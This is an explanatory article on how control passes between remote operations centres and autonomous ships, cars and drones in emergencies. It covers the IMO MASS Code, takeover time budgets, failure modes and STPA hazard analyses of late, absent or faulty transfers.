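# Transfer of control between remote operations centres and autonomous vehicles in emergencies, and what happens when the human fallback is missing

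## How control passes between a remote centre and an autonomous vehicle

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from a vehicle from which people can monitor or operate some or all of the vehicle's functions. Older shipping papers call it a shore control centre. Companies that run automated ships, driverless taxis and drones use such centres because the automation can manage most but not all of a journey. When the automation cannot handle a situation, a remote operator, a qualified person who monitors or operates the vehicle from the centre, is meant to step in and restore safety as the human fallback. This works only if control reaches the right person in time and everyone concerned knows who has it. Control may also have to pass from people to automation when a centre loses its power, connection or building.

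Most of the vocabulary for ships comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a non-mandatory code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The code's effective date is 1 July 2026.

### One ship, two emergencies

In a hypothetical example, a container ship with nobody on board is travelling at twelve knots along a rocky coast at night. Its navigation system follows a voyage plan that a person ashore has approved. One remote operator, two hundred kilometres away, monitors this ship and three others.

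In the first emergency, a ferry approaches from starboard, a cluster of fishing boats lies ahead and a shoal blocks the way to port. The collision regulations require the ship to keep clear of the ferry and the fishing boats, but the navigation system finds no combination of course and speed that satisfies all its limits, so it alerts the operator, who is busy with another ship. She opens the camera and radar pictures, calls the ferry by radio, takes control, slows the ship and lets the ferry pass ahead. Once the water is clear, she hands control back to the navigation system.

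Two different limits matter here. The navigation system has left its operational design domain, the conditions within which its makers designed that one function to work. The ship as a whole is still inside its operational envelope, the conditions and capabilities within which the authorities approved it to operate, because the approval counted on an operator for cases like this. IMO calls such a condition a degraded state. (On the road the distinction is lost: there, the operational design domain covers the whole driving system.)

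In the second emergency, a week later, the sea is calm, but a fire in the centre forces the operator to leave. If no other centre can take over and the ship's approval required a staffed centre, the ship is now outside its operational envelope, even though nothing on board has failed. It should then enter a fallback state, a predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope. For instance, it might slow down and hold its position, or make for an anchorage. This state is distinct from the human fallback, which is an arrangement with a person. For road vehicles, the counterpart of the fallback state is the minimal risk condition, usually a stopped vehicle. In IMO's terms, a ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

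The seriousness of losing the centre therefore depends partly on which operations the ship is approved for. If its owner had obtained approval for long ocean passages without contact, the ship would still be within its operating envelope when the fire started and could continue its voyage.

A fire at the remote centre also differs from a lost link, which is a break in the connection between a vehicle and its remote operator. The link may keep working after the operator has left, because computers elsewhere in the building can still exchange data with the ship. A check of the connection alone would then show no fault, and the problem would appear only when a request went unanswered. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects both outages and unanswered requests to happen, and concludes that the automation will ultimately be in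 charge and must find a solution. This is a problem if the ferry and the fishing boats appear during the fire, because the human fallback exists for situations in which the automation has no solution.

### Four kinds of transfer

The encounter with the ferry involves a takeover, in which control passes from the automation to a person, and then a release to automation, in which the person hands control back. The fire forces a release, so the operator cannot first check that the automation can handle the situation, as they could in a planned release. Control of road vehicles can pass back and forth in the same way. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes "event-based remote driving", in which the automation requests a remote driver, who drives for a limited stretch or period before the automation continues the trip.

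Control can also pass between operators or between centres, such as at a change of watch or when one centre takes over the ships of another that is on fire. The two sides can talk during these transfers, which seems to help. In a survey of experienced ships' captains, reported in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues found that the captains rated a spoken handover from a junior officer as effective more often than bridge alarms. The captains served on crewed ships and answered from memory, so the finding only suggests that the same is true of remote centres. An evacuation may also leave no time to talk. Transfers between people add the risk that two control stations command the same ship, or that each leaves it to the other. IMO's code rules out control from more than one location at the same time.

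The last kind is a transfer from the remote operator to a person at the scene, such as a technician who climbs into a stalled taxi or a boarding party that a tug brings to a drifting ship. People at the scene can see, hear and smell what the cameras miss, and they can make repairs. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a port-entry case in which a small crew is already on board and can take over some nautical or technical tasks. If a ship is uncrewed, someone has to reach it first, which may be impossible in bad weather.

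### The steps of a takeover

Whether a person takes over in time depends on two intervals. The takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control action. The time budget runs from the request to the last moment when action can still prevent harm, which comes well before the harm itself. For example, if a ship would strike a ferry ten minutes after the request and needs four minutes to slow or turn clear, the time budget is six minutes. An operator who first touches the controls in the seventh minute is too late to prevent the collision.

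To hand over control, the automation must first recognise that it is at, or preferably near, the edge of its design domain. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation models on the bridge* that this is hard because conventional collision-avoidance software works on positions and speeds, whereas some hazards depend on meaning. A diver's flag signals people in the water, but the software may classify it as a small floating object or miss it entirely. The system can then leave its design domain with no sign that it has done so. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) sorts remote operation into four scenarios. In the first three, the system detects the problem, and the operator either approves its proposed solution, rejects the proposal and acts manually, or receives no proposal and must find a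 solution. In the fourth, only the operator notices the problem. The ferry encounter belongs to the third scenario and the unseen diver to the fourth, in which the system never sends the request that starts the operator's response time.

The alert then has to cross the link and appear on the right screen. Porathe sketches a display for such alerts. An orange border marks a warning that needs no manual action, an icon shows the other vessel as it would look from the bridge, and red pie charts count down to when the ship will carry out its own proposed manoeuvre. The countdown is valuable because it makes clear what the ship will do if nobody responds. It works only if the automation has assessed the situation correctly and has a manoeuvre to propose.

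Getting the operator's attention is a separate step from sounding an alarm, because the operator may have been idle for hours or be absorbed in another ship's problem. Porathe asks whether the response time should be "six seconds or six minutes" but gives no single answer, because it depends on how complex the situation is and how much awareness of it the operator has lost. He instead proposes operator readiness levels, in which each operator's schedule sets how quickly they should respond and the automation adjusts its behaviour to match.

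The operator then has to take authority and regain situation awareness, and it is safer to regain awareness first. Authority can pass in an instant; on the joystick that Porathe describes, pressing a button suspends automatic operation. Situation awareness takes longer. It consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, and an operator who sees the ferry's lights has only the first part. If authority passes first, the ship is for a while under the command of someone who does not understand its situation. The captains in the study by Wróbel and colleagues are called, arrive on the bridge, gain situation awareness and only then take control. Porathe's rule is that the automation should never give up and hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

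Something has to steer between the alert and the human override, so Christensen and colleagues have the vessel make a short, cautious manoeuvre. Their prototype uses a vision-language model, software that interprets images and text together, to choose from a handful of paths already checked for open water, or to hold position when uncertain. An operator in the centre can override it with a joystick at any moment. On 40 harbour scenes, models that responded in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones, and the whole sequence worked in a run on the water. These results are evidence that the idea is feasible in a harbour with cameras only, but a loaded cargo ship in a crosswind has far fewer cautious manoeuvres to choose from.

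After that, the operator decides, acts, and waits while the command travels back across the link, the rudder or engine responds, and the hull changes its motion.

A failure at any of these steps can be late, absent or faulty. A late step does happen, but it leaves too little of the time budget for the rest; the same delay may be harmless on an empty ocean. An absent step never happens. A faulty one happens, perhaps promptly, with the wrong content. In the case of the ferry, this is what they could look like:

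| Step | Late | Absent | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system recognises the conflict when the ferry is already close | The software has no category for the hazard and raises no alarm | The system reports the wrong vessel |
| Alert | A weak link delays the message | The link is down | The alarm names the wrong cause |
| Attention | The operator first finishes with another ship | Nobody is at the desk | The operator silences the alarm and returns to other work |
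| Transfer of authority | The override demands a login | The automation keeps steering | Operator and automation both steer, or neither does |
| Situation awareness | The operator is still studying the radar when the budget ends | The operator acts on the alarm text alone | The operator takes an old camera image for a live one |
| Decision | The operator waits for certainty | The operator leaves the choice to automation that has none to offer | The operator chooses a course over the shoal |
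| Action | The operator has to search for the control | The command never leaves the console | The operator enters port instead of starboard |
| Vehicle response | The ship begins to turn too late to clear the ferry | The rudder does not move | Wind and current carry the ship off the new course |

Neurohr and colleagues trace hazards in a remote centre to the data connection, the human-machine interface and the operator. They add a further category for equipment that works as its makers specified but is still inadequate. One of their examples is an interface that shows outdated information without a proper warning. This could lead an operator to mistake an old image for a live one, and an investigator who looked only at the last human act would miss the cause.

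### Monitoring, assistance and driving

A remote operator's options in an emergency depend on the role the system allows. In remote monitoring, the operator observes the vehicle and its data. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control of its own motion and the operator advises it or confirms something for it, such as that an object in the road is an empty bag. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes. The definitions for road vehicles go back to J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. As Shi and colleagues quote it, remote assistance is "event-driven" and is meant to let the trip continue when the automation meets something it cannot manage, while remote driving means performing part or all of the driving task in real time.

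Researchers disagree over whether monitoring is a separate role. Shi and colleagues treat it as a precondition of the other two roles, while *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) treats it as a mode of its own, in which the operator cannot take over any of the driving. On the second view, an operator who is only monitoring cannot serve as the human fallback in an emergency. Shi and colleagues also report a proposal for another category, remote intervention, which covers commands such as a safe stop or permission to start. A stop command overrides the automation without requiring the operator to drive.

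Under the definitions used here, only remote driving involves a takeover. In remote assistance the vehicle keeps control throughout, so if no answer arrives, it typically waits with its automation still working. A failed takeover, however, can leave a moving vehicle with no competent controller.

Ships have a similar scale under other names. Neurohr and colleagues take four modes from the technical specification ISO/TS 23860: monitoring; strategic control, which gives instructions to a whole fleet; tactical control, which adjusts a ship's route or speed in cooperation with its automation; and direct control, which overrides that automation. Tactical control is close to remote assistance, and direct control to remote driving. Porathe doubts that fully manual control is realistic for operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills. He suggests that they set a heading and a speed,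 or drag waypoints on a chart, and keep a joystick for emergencies. This is somewhat uncomfortable, because operators would then have to use their least practised control in an emergency.

### One operator, many vehicles

Most maritime centres today assign one operator to one vessel, according to Christensen and colleagues, but the industry aims for one person or a small team to supervise many. Porathe reports that the European research project MUNIN envisaged one operator supervising six unmanned ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters, and probably one during mooring.

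An operator who supervises one ferry may have followed it for some minutes before an alert and need only seconds to act. If she supervises six ships, the alert may concern one she has not looked at since her watch began. Two ships may also need her at once, and the second must then wait until she has dealt with the first. Her other duties also take up her time. For road vehicles, the *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) lists communication, emergency handling and fleet management among a centre's tasks, which it divides between remote operators and a fleet manager. As of late 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can robustly supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

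The number of ships per operator also matters in the second emergency. A fire in a centre where ten operators each watch six ships leaves sixty ships without a human operator, compared with one ship if the centre has one operator watching one ship. To take over all sixty, a second centre would need enough free operators to understand sixty situations at once.

### Stopped, drifting and airborne

How long a vehicle can safely do without a human depends on its physics. A car can brake to a standstill and stay there with its engine off. It may stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing, but it will not then move somewhere worse. An airborne drone must use energy to stay up, so its fallback has to end in a landing before its battery or fuel runs out, whether or not a human responds.

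A ship that loses power drifts unless it can anchor, which requires suitable depth and a bottom the anchor can grip. Porathe's example is the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast on 23 March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. He wrote before the final accident report and relied on an interim report and press accounts. According to these, the automation shut down the diesel generators to protect them when their lubricating oil ran low. This was a reasonable safe state for the machinery, but it put the ship in serious danger. The ship dropped both anchors but kept drifting towards the shoals. It was about a ship's length from grounding when the engineers on board got the first generators running again, after roughly half an hour.

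## What the safety rules expect of the human fallback

The engineers who restarted *Viking Sky*'s generators were on board. Rules for remotely supervised ships make the stronger assumption that a person far away can take over in time and restore safety. Regulators differ in how much they rely on this assumption. The IMO includes a prepared human in the requirements for approving a ship, whereas most road regulators expect the vehicle to reach safety by itself, and aviation regulators plan for the remote pilot losing contact with the aircraft.

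### Status and scope of the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted its code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code) in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should". *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), IMO's statement on the outcome of the session, describes the voluntary period as a chance for governments to try the code before a binding version follows. Until then, the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, decides what counts as compliance.

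The code covers cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft, so a driverless city ferry would need approval on some other basis. IMO also asks governments to apply the code to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. If people ashore operate only one function of a crewed ship, the code applies to that function.

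Most of the provisions on takeover are in Part II, whose principles apply in every case. Part III sets goals for particular functions, such as navigation and connectivity, and a flag state may agree to waive whole chapters of it. Because the requirement that an override work immediately is in Part III, a ship could be approved without meeting it. The more general principle in Part II that operators must be able to override the system would still apply.

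### From normal operation to a contingency plan

IMO arranges the conditions of a ship in a chain, in which each step has a prepared response.

| Condition of the ship | IMO's term | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| The ship and its functions work within their limits | Normal operation | The voyage continues |
| One function has left its operational design domain, but the ship can still operate within its envelope | Degraded state | The system raises an alert, and another system or a person makes up for the lost function |
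| The ship has left its envelope and entered a predefined state | Fallback state | The ship avoids harm while it returns to its envelope |
| The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | Unsafe state | The system raises an alert, and people carry out a contingency plan |

The envelope sets out where the ship may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what connectivity, and which tasks belong to people and which to systems. It also has to include every degraded state the designers can reasonably foresee. The encounter with the ferry therefore stays within the envelope as long as an operator responds.

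If she does not respond, the ship has arguably left its envelope, because nobody is doing a task that the envelope assigns to a person. IMO does not draw this conclusion. If nobody acknowledges the first alarm for a fire on board, it asks for a secondary alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship. It describes no comparable step for an unanswered request to take over navigation, and it sets no time after which silence should count as absence. The general principles for alerts come from an existing standard for alarms on a ship's bridge, where an officer is normally within earshot.

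The fallback state must be testable in advance and must not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one fallback state, each independent of the others. The ship's anchors must work remotely or automatically in a fallback state, and its machinery must tolerate losing the connection. IMO calls the fallback state an additional layer of mitigation, so formally the remote operator is not the last barrier.

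The text is weaker than that on one point, because no general provision requires a ship to enter its fallback state without human help. Other provisions imply this requirement when the link is lost, since an operator ashore cannot start anything on a ship they cannot reach. But for cases where the link works, a designer could satisfy the wording with a fallback state that only an operator can start. If a flag state approved such a ship, the operator would be the last barrier, and the ship would not enter its fallback state if they failed to act.

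Schipper and Hijdra (2025) take a more cautious approach in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*. Working at the research institute MARIN, they studied remotely controlled inland vessels for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency. They treat total failure of the data connection as a critical risk unless proven otherwise. They want a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse until the vessel has a reliable automatic mode that can hold a safe position or track. They also assume that the boatmaster on board can take back control at any time. The last barrier is still a person, but one who doesn't depend on the data connection. Keeping that person on board gives up much of the saving in crew that makes remote control attractive.

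### What the operator has to be able to do

IMO reasons that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the people responsible must "always be able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions. It adds that they should do so without risk to the outcome of the task. This probably means that the transfer should not itself endanger the ship. No takeover could be entirely without risk, because every transfer of control carries some.

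Operators must have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. This order sensibly puts awareness before authority. Under a separate principle for software, people should be able to take over or adjust what the system is doing quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption.

The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give control immediately. Independence matters because a frozen navigation computer must not be able to block the command that would bypass it. However, even an independent override still depends on the link.

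Once an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master," should be able to take control until the emergency is over. They do not have to take control, so the automation may keep steering as long as they could replace it. IMO does not define "dedicated". The word could mean operators with no other duties or merely operators whom the centre has named in advance, and the difference is large for someone monitoring four ships.

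The master is responsible for the ship and may work at the centre if nobody is on board, but must be on the ship if anybody is. Several masters may be responsible in turn during a voyage, but only one at a time. A master who receives command in a centre, or from another centre, must first have enough time to establish situation awareness and become familiar with the ship. These provisions reduce confusion over who has command, but they do not prevent one master from being responsible for several ships at once.

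### Always prepared, with ample time, immediately

These three demands can be compatible because they apply to different things, though someone with ample time may not seem to need an override that works immediately. "Immediately" refers to the equipment, which must pass control without delay when the operator gives the command. "Ample time" refers to how early the warning comes, and "always prepared" to the state of the person. An early warning lengthens the time budget, and preparation and quick equipment shorten the takeover time.

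Whether they are compatible depends on how far ahead the system recognises the danger. Suppose the container ship from the earlier example, still travelling at twelve knots, has an unlit barge at anchor in its path. The ship covers a nautical mile in five minutes and needs four minutes to slow or turn clear. If the system recognises the barge three miles away, the ship would hit it in fifteen minutes, so the time budget is eleven. The operator can safely set aside another ship's problem, study the radar and still act in time. If the system recognises the barge only one mile away, the time budget is one minute, which does not give her ample time even though the override works just as fast.

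If the alert comes with one minute left, the operator needs to understand the situation already, which is unlikely if she has been watching three other ships instead of this one. "Always prepared" can mean that she follows the ship continuously, which makes it very hard to supervise several ships in busy waters. It can also mean that she is qualified, awake and at her desk, ready to start learning the situation, which is enough only when the warning comes early. IMO does not say which it means, though it asks centres to design watchkeeping duties so that operators stay attentive.

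IMO tries to secure early warnings by saying that each autonomous system should detect whether it is within its design domain, and that there should be an alert when a critical system has left its domain or is about to. This helps with limits that a computer can measure, such as wind speed or sensor failure, but much less with a hazard that the system misclassifies, like the diver's flag.

An immediate override is most valuable when an operator notices a hazard, such as a diver, because she needs no preparation beyond what she has just seen. But it also lets an operator who does not understand the situation take control of the ship. A designer could lock the override until the operator confirms that she is ready, but this would delay the operator who spotted the diver, so IMO is probably right to leave the lock out. Training and good displays must instead ensure that operators are ready to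 take control.

The three demands are therefore compatible for slow, foreseeable problems but not for sudden ones. A ship can reduce the conflict by slowing down as soon as it raises the alert, before anyone has answered, which extends the one minute available. The IMO's wording permits this but does not require it.

### No number of seconds, no number of ships

IMO sets neither a takeover time nor a limit on the number of ships per operator. This is defensible because the code is deliberately neutral about technology and has to cover both a bulk carrier in mid-ocean and a coaster in a crowded strait. Any single figure would be needlessly strict for the first and too lax for the second. But without figures, inspectors have no standard for judging what counts as "ample", and two flag states could approve very different arrangements under the same wording.

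IMO instead provides a procedure. A centre needs a separate minimum-staffing document for each ship. If it operates several ships, it also needs a joint plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag state concerned must approve. IMO notes that if a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need review. The operators' screens must sort alerts by ship and let one desk pass a ship's alerts to another, which helps only if someone is free at the other desk.

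To gain approval, the company must submit a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to systems in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, detailed enough to judge the operators' expected workload. Remote operators must take part in validating the systems in realistic cases, and simulation is not allowed to replace full-scale tests. A flag state could use these steps to require a stated time budget for each kind of takeover and trials in which operators meet it, but nothing obliges it to.

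The rules similarly leave open what qualifications remote operators need. Operators should be at least as qualified as STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, requires, with extra training in remote work. A flag state may also treat the centre as part of the ship's bridge or engine room, so that the convention's watchkeeping rules apply there. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of how such centres perform to decide this, but the working group kept the provision.

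### Road vehicles: the car must stop by itself

Road regulators often start from the automation levels in SAE's standard J3016. At level 3, the system drives but expects a person to take over on request. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition on its own when it can no longer continue within its operational design domain, even if nobody responds. By this measure, a cargo ship whose operator is two hundred kilometres away but must always be prepared to take over is closer to level 3.

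Under California Department of Motor Vehicles rules that took effect in 2018, a company that tests cars without a driver must certify that they meet level 4 or 5 and maintain a link to a remote operator, who monitors the car and can talk to its passengers. The operator may also be able to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition, but the 2018 rules require neither. The operator therefore supplements a safety barrier that the car already has. The department began revising the rules in 2025. That December, a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis standing in the streets and prompted calls for stricter rules.

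California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, also sets a time limit. From July 2026, emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This limit does not cover how soon a human must help a single stuck car.

German law describes the remote human's job more closely. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor" for autonomous vehicles, a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and it must stop by itself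 if the link breaks. The Act also requires the car to notify the supervisor with sufficient time in reserve, which is as vague as IMO's "ample time". The vagueness matters less here because the supervisor is again an addition, and the car can become safe without an answer.

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A car with an operator of the kind IMO describes, always prepared to take over, would probably not qualify. For journeys without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems, but the car must be able to drive safely without someone ready to correct it. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

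Shipping cannot simply copy these rules, because a ship cannot stop as dependably as a car. IMO therefore has reason to want a prepared human as well as a fallback state, and to be stricter than the road rules about how quickly that human must respond. However, IMO says less about response times than one would hope.

### Drones: a plan for the lost link

Aviation regulators expect that drones will sometimes lose the link to their remote pilots. For most classes of small drone, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires a reliable and predictable way to regain the link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that limits the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The remote pilot is therefore in charge while the link holds, with the drone's automation as the last safeguard if it is lost.

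International Civil Aviation Organization standards for larger remotely piloted aircraft include a "decision time", the longest interruption permitted before the link counts as lost. The aircraft then follows a procedure its operator planned beforehand. In the United States it also transmits the transponder code 7400, which signals the lost link to air traffic controllers. Controllers can move other aircraft out of its way because they know roughly what it will do next.

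IMO's code lacks a decision time of this kind, at which the system stops waiting for the human and begins the prepared response. In the aviation version, the clock starts when the connection deteriorates, so it would not start if the operator were absent while the link still worked. To cover that case, the clock would have to start when a request goes unanswered.

### The timetable for binding rules

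IMO plans to draft a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations at the May session called these dates unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept 2030 as its target for adoption but conceded that it might have to revisit that date, according to IMO's report of the session.

An "experience-building phase" comes first. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, its purpose is to collect and analyse data on how the voluntary code works and identify changes supported by the evidence. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May and expects to return to it in December 2026. Much of the work on the human fallback has been left until this phase. The committee postponed a proposal from Saudi Arabia to include human-automation interaction in the code. Detailed guidance on training remote operators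 is also planned for this phase, and mandatory standards are to follow later.

The group's draft tasks for December include a reporting template that lists the data governments should supply. If the template includes the time of each takeover request and of the operator's first control action, IMO will have real takeover times from ships at sea before it drafts the binding text. The data should be available, since logs under the code should be detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and the automation's decisions. But ships and centres need to keep those logs for only 30 days, so data that nobody requests promptly may be gone by the time drafting starts.

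## Models and hazard analyses of late, absent and faulty transfers

Collecting real takeover times from ships operating under the code will take years. Until then, much of the evidence about failed transfers comes from calculations and hazard analyses. Two short calculations show that a remote operator must act in time and must succeed in situations that the automation has just failed to handle. Hazard analyses look for ways she might fail at either.

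### Fitting a takeover into the time budget

A takeover succeeds only if the takeover time fits within the time budget, which already leaves room for the ship's response. Written out step by step, the condition is:

alert + attention + awareness + decision + transfer ≤ time budget

Suppose the container ship from the earlier examples meets another ship head-on, each making 12 knots. They close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles per minute. The navigation system raises the alert when they are 4 miles apart, and the container ship has to start its turn by the time they are 1 mile apart. The time budget is the 7.5 minutes the ships take to cover the 3 miles in between. The container ship needs the last mile, another 2.5 minutes, to turn clear.

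The operator takes half a minute to notice the alert, one minute to leave another ship in a safe condition, four minutes to understand the encounter, one minute to decide, and half a minute to take control and enter a new course. These steps take seven minutes in total, so she starts the turn with thirty seconds to spare. If any step takes one minute longer, she starts the turn too late, with the ships 0.8 miles apart.

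A delay before the alert has the same effect. If the system recognises the conflict at 3.5 miles instead of 4, the time available falls to 6.25 minutes and the seven-minute takeover fails, even though the operator has done nothing differently. Measuring only her response time would not reveal the problem.

Slowing down helps if the ship does it early. If the container ship were travelling at six knots instead of twelve, the two ships would close at 18 knots and take ten minutes to cover the 3 miles between them. The real gain would be smaller because a loaded ship loses speed gradually. Even stopping would give only limited extra time, because the other ship would keep coming at twelve knots.

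An average takeover time is a poor guide to whether a centre meets the condition. If takeovers were spread evenly between five and nine minutes, the average would be seven, which is within the 7.5-minute budget, but three in eight would exceed it. A flag state that wants to know whether an operator has "ample time" should therefore ask about the slowest takeovers.

A car leaves a remote operator far less time than a ship does. At 30 miles per hour it covers about 67 metres in five seconds, and in seven minutes it would cover three and a half miles, far beyond the range of its sensors. An operator who starts with no knowledge of the scene has little chance of preventing a collision at that speed, though she can be useful once the car has stopped. At sea, having several minutes makes a remote takeover at least possible. Whether seven minutes is a realistic takeover time has to be judged from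 the surveys of captains and the simulator experiments.

### When the same cause defeats the automation and the human

Acting in time isn't enough if the operator can't solve the problem. The risk that remains after both safeguards is:

chance that the automation fails × chance that the human fails, given that the automation has failed

Suppose the automation fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. If the operator then fails one time in ten, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If the operator fails six times in ten, both fail in 6 of every 10,000, so the risk is six times higher with the same automation. A takeover that comes too late counts as a human failure here, so the three slow takeovers in eight from the example above would by themselves put the operator's chance of failure at 0.375.

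The condition "given that the automation has failed" matters because whatever made an encounter difficult for the software may also make it difficult for a person. A company might find that its operators fail one time in ten in drills with clear pictures and a working link, but they may fail more often in the encounters that the automation could not handle.

A sensor fault can affect the software and the remote operator at the same time. If salt covers a camera lens, neither can see a fishing boat through it. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, a report by the ship classification company DNV GL for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) point out that a remote operator relies largely on the same input data as the control system. The operator can do better than the system only if the data contain something that she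 can interpret and the software cannot, such as a camera image in which she can tell a kayak from a floating log.

If the link fails, the operator is certain to fail too, because her commands cannot reach the ship. The automation may also lose weather and route updates. A storm can cause all of these problems at once. High waves hide small craft from the radar, rain degrades the cameras and perhaps the satellite signal, and wind limits how the ship can manoeuvre. The storm may also cause trouble for several ships at the same time, so the operator has to divide her attention when each ship needs it.

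A second illustrative calculation shows how shared causes could lead to a figure like 0.6. Suppose that three out of every eight automation failures are misinterpretations of good sensor data, which the operator fails to correct one time in ten. The other five have a cause that also affects the operator, and she fails to correct these nine times in ten. Her average chance of failure across all eight is then 0.6.

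These proportions affect where an engineer should focus. Removing all interpretation errors would cut the automation's failures by more than a third but the remaining risk by only about 6%, because the operator was already catching most of those errors. Giving her an independent view of the scene, with separate sensors and a second link, would cut the remaining risk by 83% if it reduced her failure rate in the shared-cause cases to one in ten. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever people are good at correcting one kind of failure and poor at correcting another. In such cases, better automation can leave the operator with fewer requests, nearly all of which she cannot resolve.

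### Analysing one command at a time

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson introduced in 2011, starts from control, whereas many older methods of hazard analysis start from a part that breaks. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to something and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on its own model of the situation, so it can give a dangerous command if that model is wrong, even when the controller itself is working perfectly.

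*A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure* (Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues, 2020) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Next, they check the commands for unsafe control actions, which are those that "in a particular context and worst-case environment will lead to a hazard". Finally, they work out how each unsafe control action could happen and how a designer could prevent it.

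*Preliminary Results of a System-theoretic Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships’ Safety* (Wróbel, Krata and Montewka, 2019) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may not give it, or may give it in an unsafe manner, at the wrong time, or for too long or too short a period. The table applies these to one command, "operator takes control", in the head-on meeting, where the collision regulations call for both ships to turn to starboard.

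| The command is | Unsafe event | Possible cause | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator leaves the automation in charge although it has found no safe course | Her screen shows that the automation is running, but not that it has no plan | The screen must show whether the automation has a safe plan |
| Given wrongly | She takes control during a correct turn to starboard and steers back to port | Her screen shows the present heading but not the intended one | The intended manoeuvre must appear beside the override |
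| Given too late | She takes control when the ships are 0.8 miles apart | The alert threshold assumes an average takeover time | The threshold must allow for slow takeovers |
| Stopped too soon | She hands back control before the other ship has passed, and the automation turns back towards its old track | The release command takes no account of traffic | The automation must have a safe plan from the present position before it accepts control |

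In the second row, every component works, including the rudder, which responds correctly, and the screen, which shows the correct heading. The operator also carries out the manoeuvre she intended. A search for broken parts would therefore miss the hazard. Analysts using STPA find it because they have to ask when taking control would itself be dangerous. The last row concerns the release of control to the automation, which is easy to overlook because the emergency seems to be over by then.

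The result depends heavily on the diagram. Chaal and colleagues found that most earlier STPA studies of autonomous ships had little design information to draw on and so remained highly abstract. They instead asked experienced seafarers what they do on board, assuming that software will take over the same functions. This makes good use of existing knowledge, but it will tend to miss tasks that exist only because the ship has no crew. For example, if the diagram leaves out the technician who can restart a server in the centre, the analysts won't consider what happens if the technician restarts it during a takeover.

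### Ships in a degraded state

Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, applied STPA to ships in a degraded state, when the rules depend most on the operator. They worked from a draft of IMO's code, accident histories, interviews and workshops with experts. They identified 31 unsafe control actions and derived from them 92 loss scenarios, which describe how each action could end in an accident, a delay or extra cost.

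Several of the scenarios are late or absent takeovers. A remote operator responds too slowly to an approaching vessel or a critical engine failure. The centre sends no navigation commands after the ship has lost its autonomy, and the ship drifts. Others are faulty takeovers, in which the centre sends two conflicting course corrections and the ship alternates between them, or an outdated command turns it onto the wrong route. After losing contact, a ship may keep executing the last command it received.

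The less obvious scenarios are more useful to a designer. In one, a security system mistakes a legitimate command for an attack and blocks an emergency stop, even though the operator acted promptly and the link worked. In others, a remote operator overrides a correct manoeuvre by the crew on board and causes a collision, or the crew cancels an emergency stop that the centre had ordered. IMO's rule against control from more than one location is meant to prevent such conflicts, but it does not guarantee that both sides know who has control.

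Park and Kim also warn that duplicate equipment may not help when both copies share a vulnerability, and that one failure can then set off others. For example, a backup sensor of the same make might sit behind the same iced-over window. In the calculation above, such a backup would lower the first figure but leave the risk from shared causes about the same.

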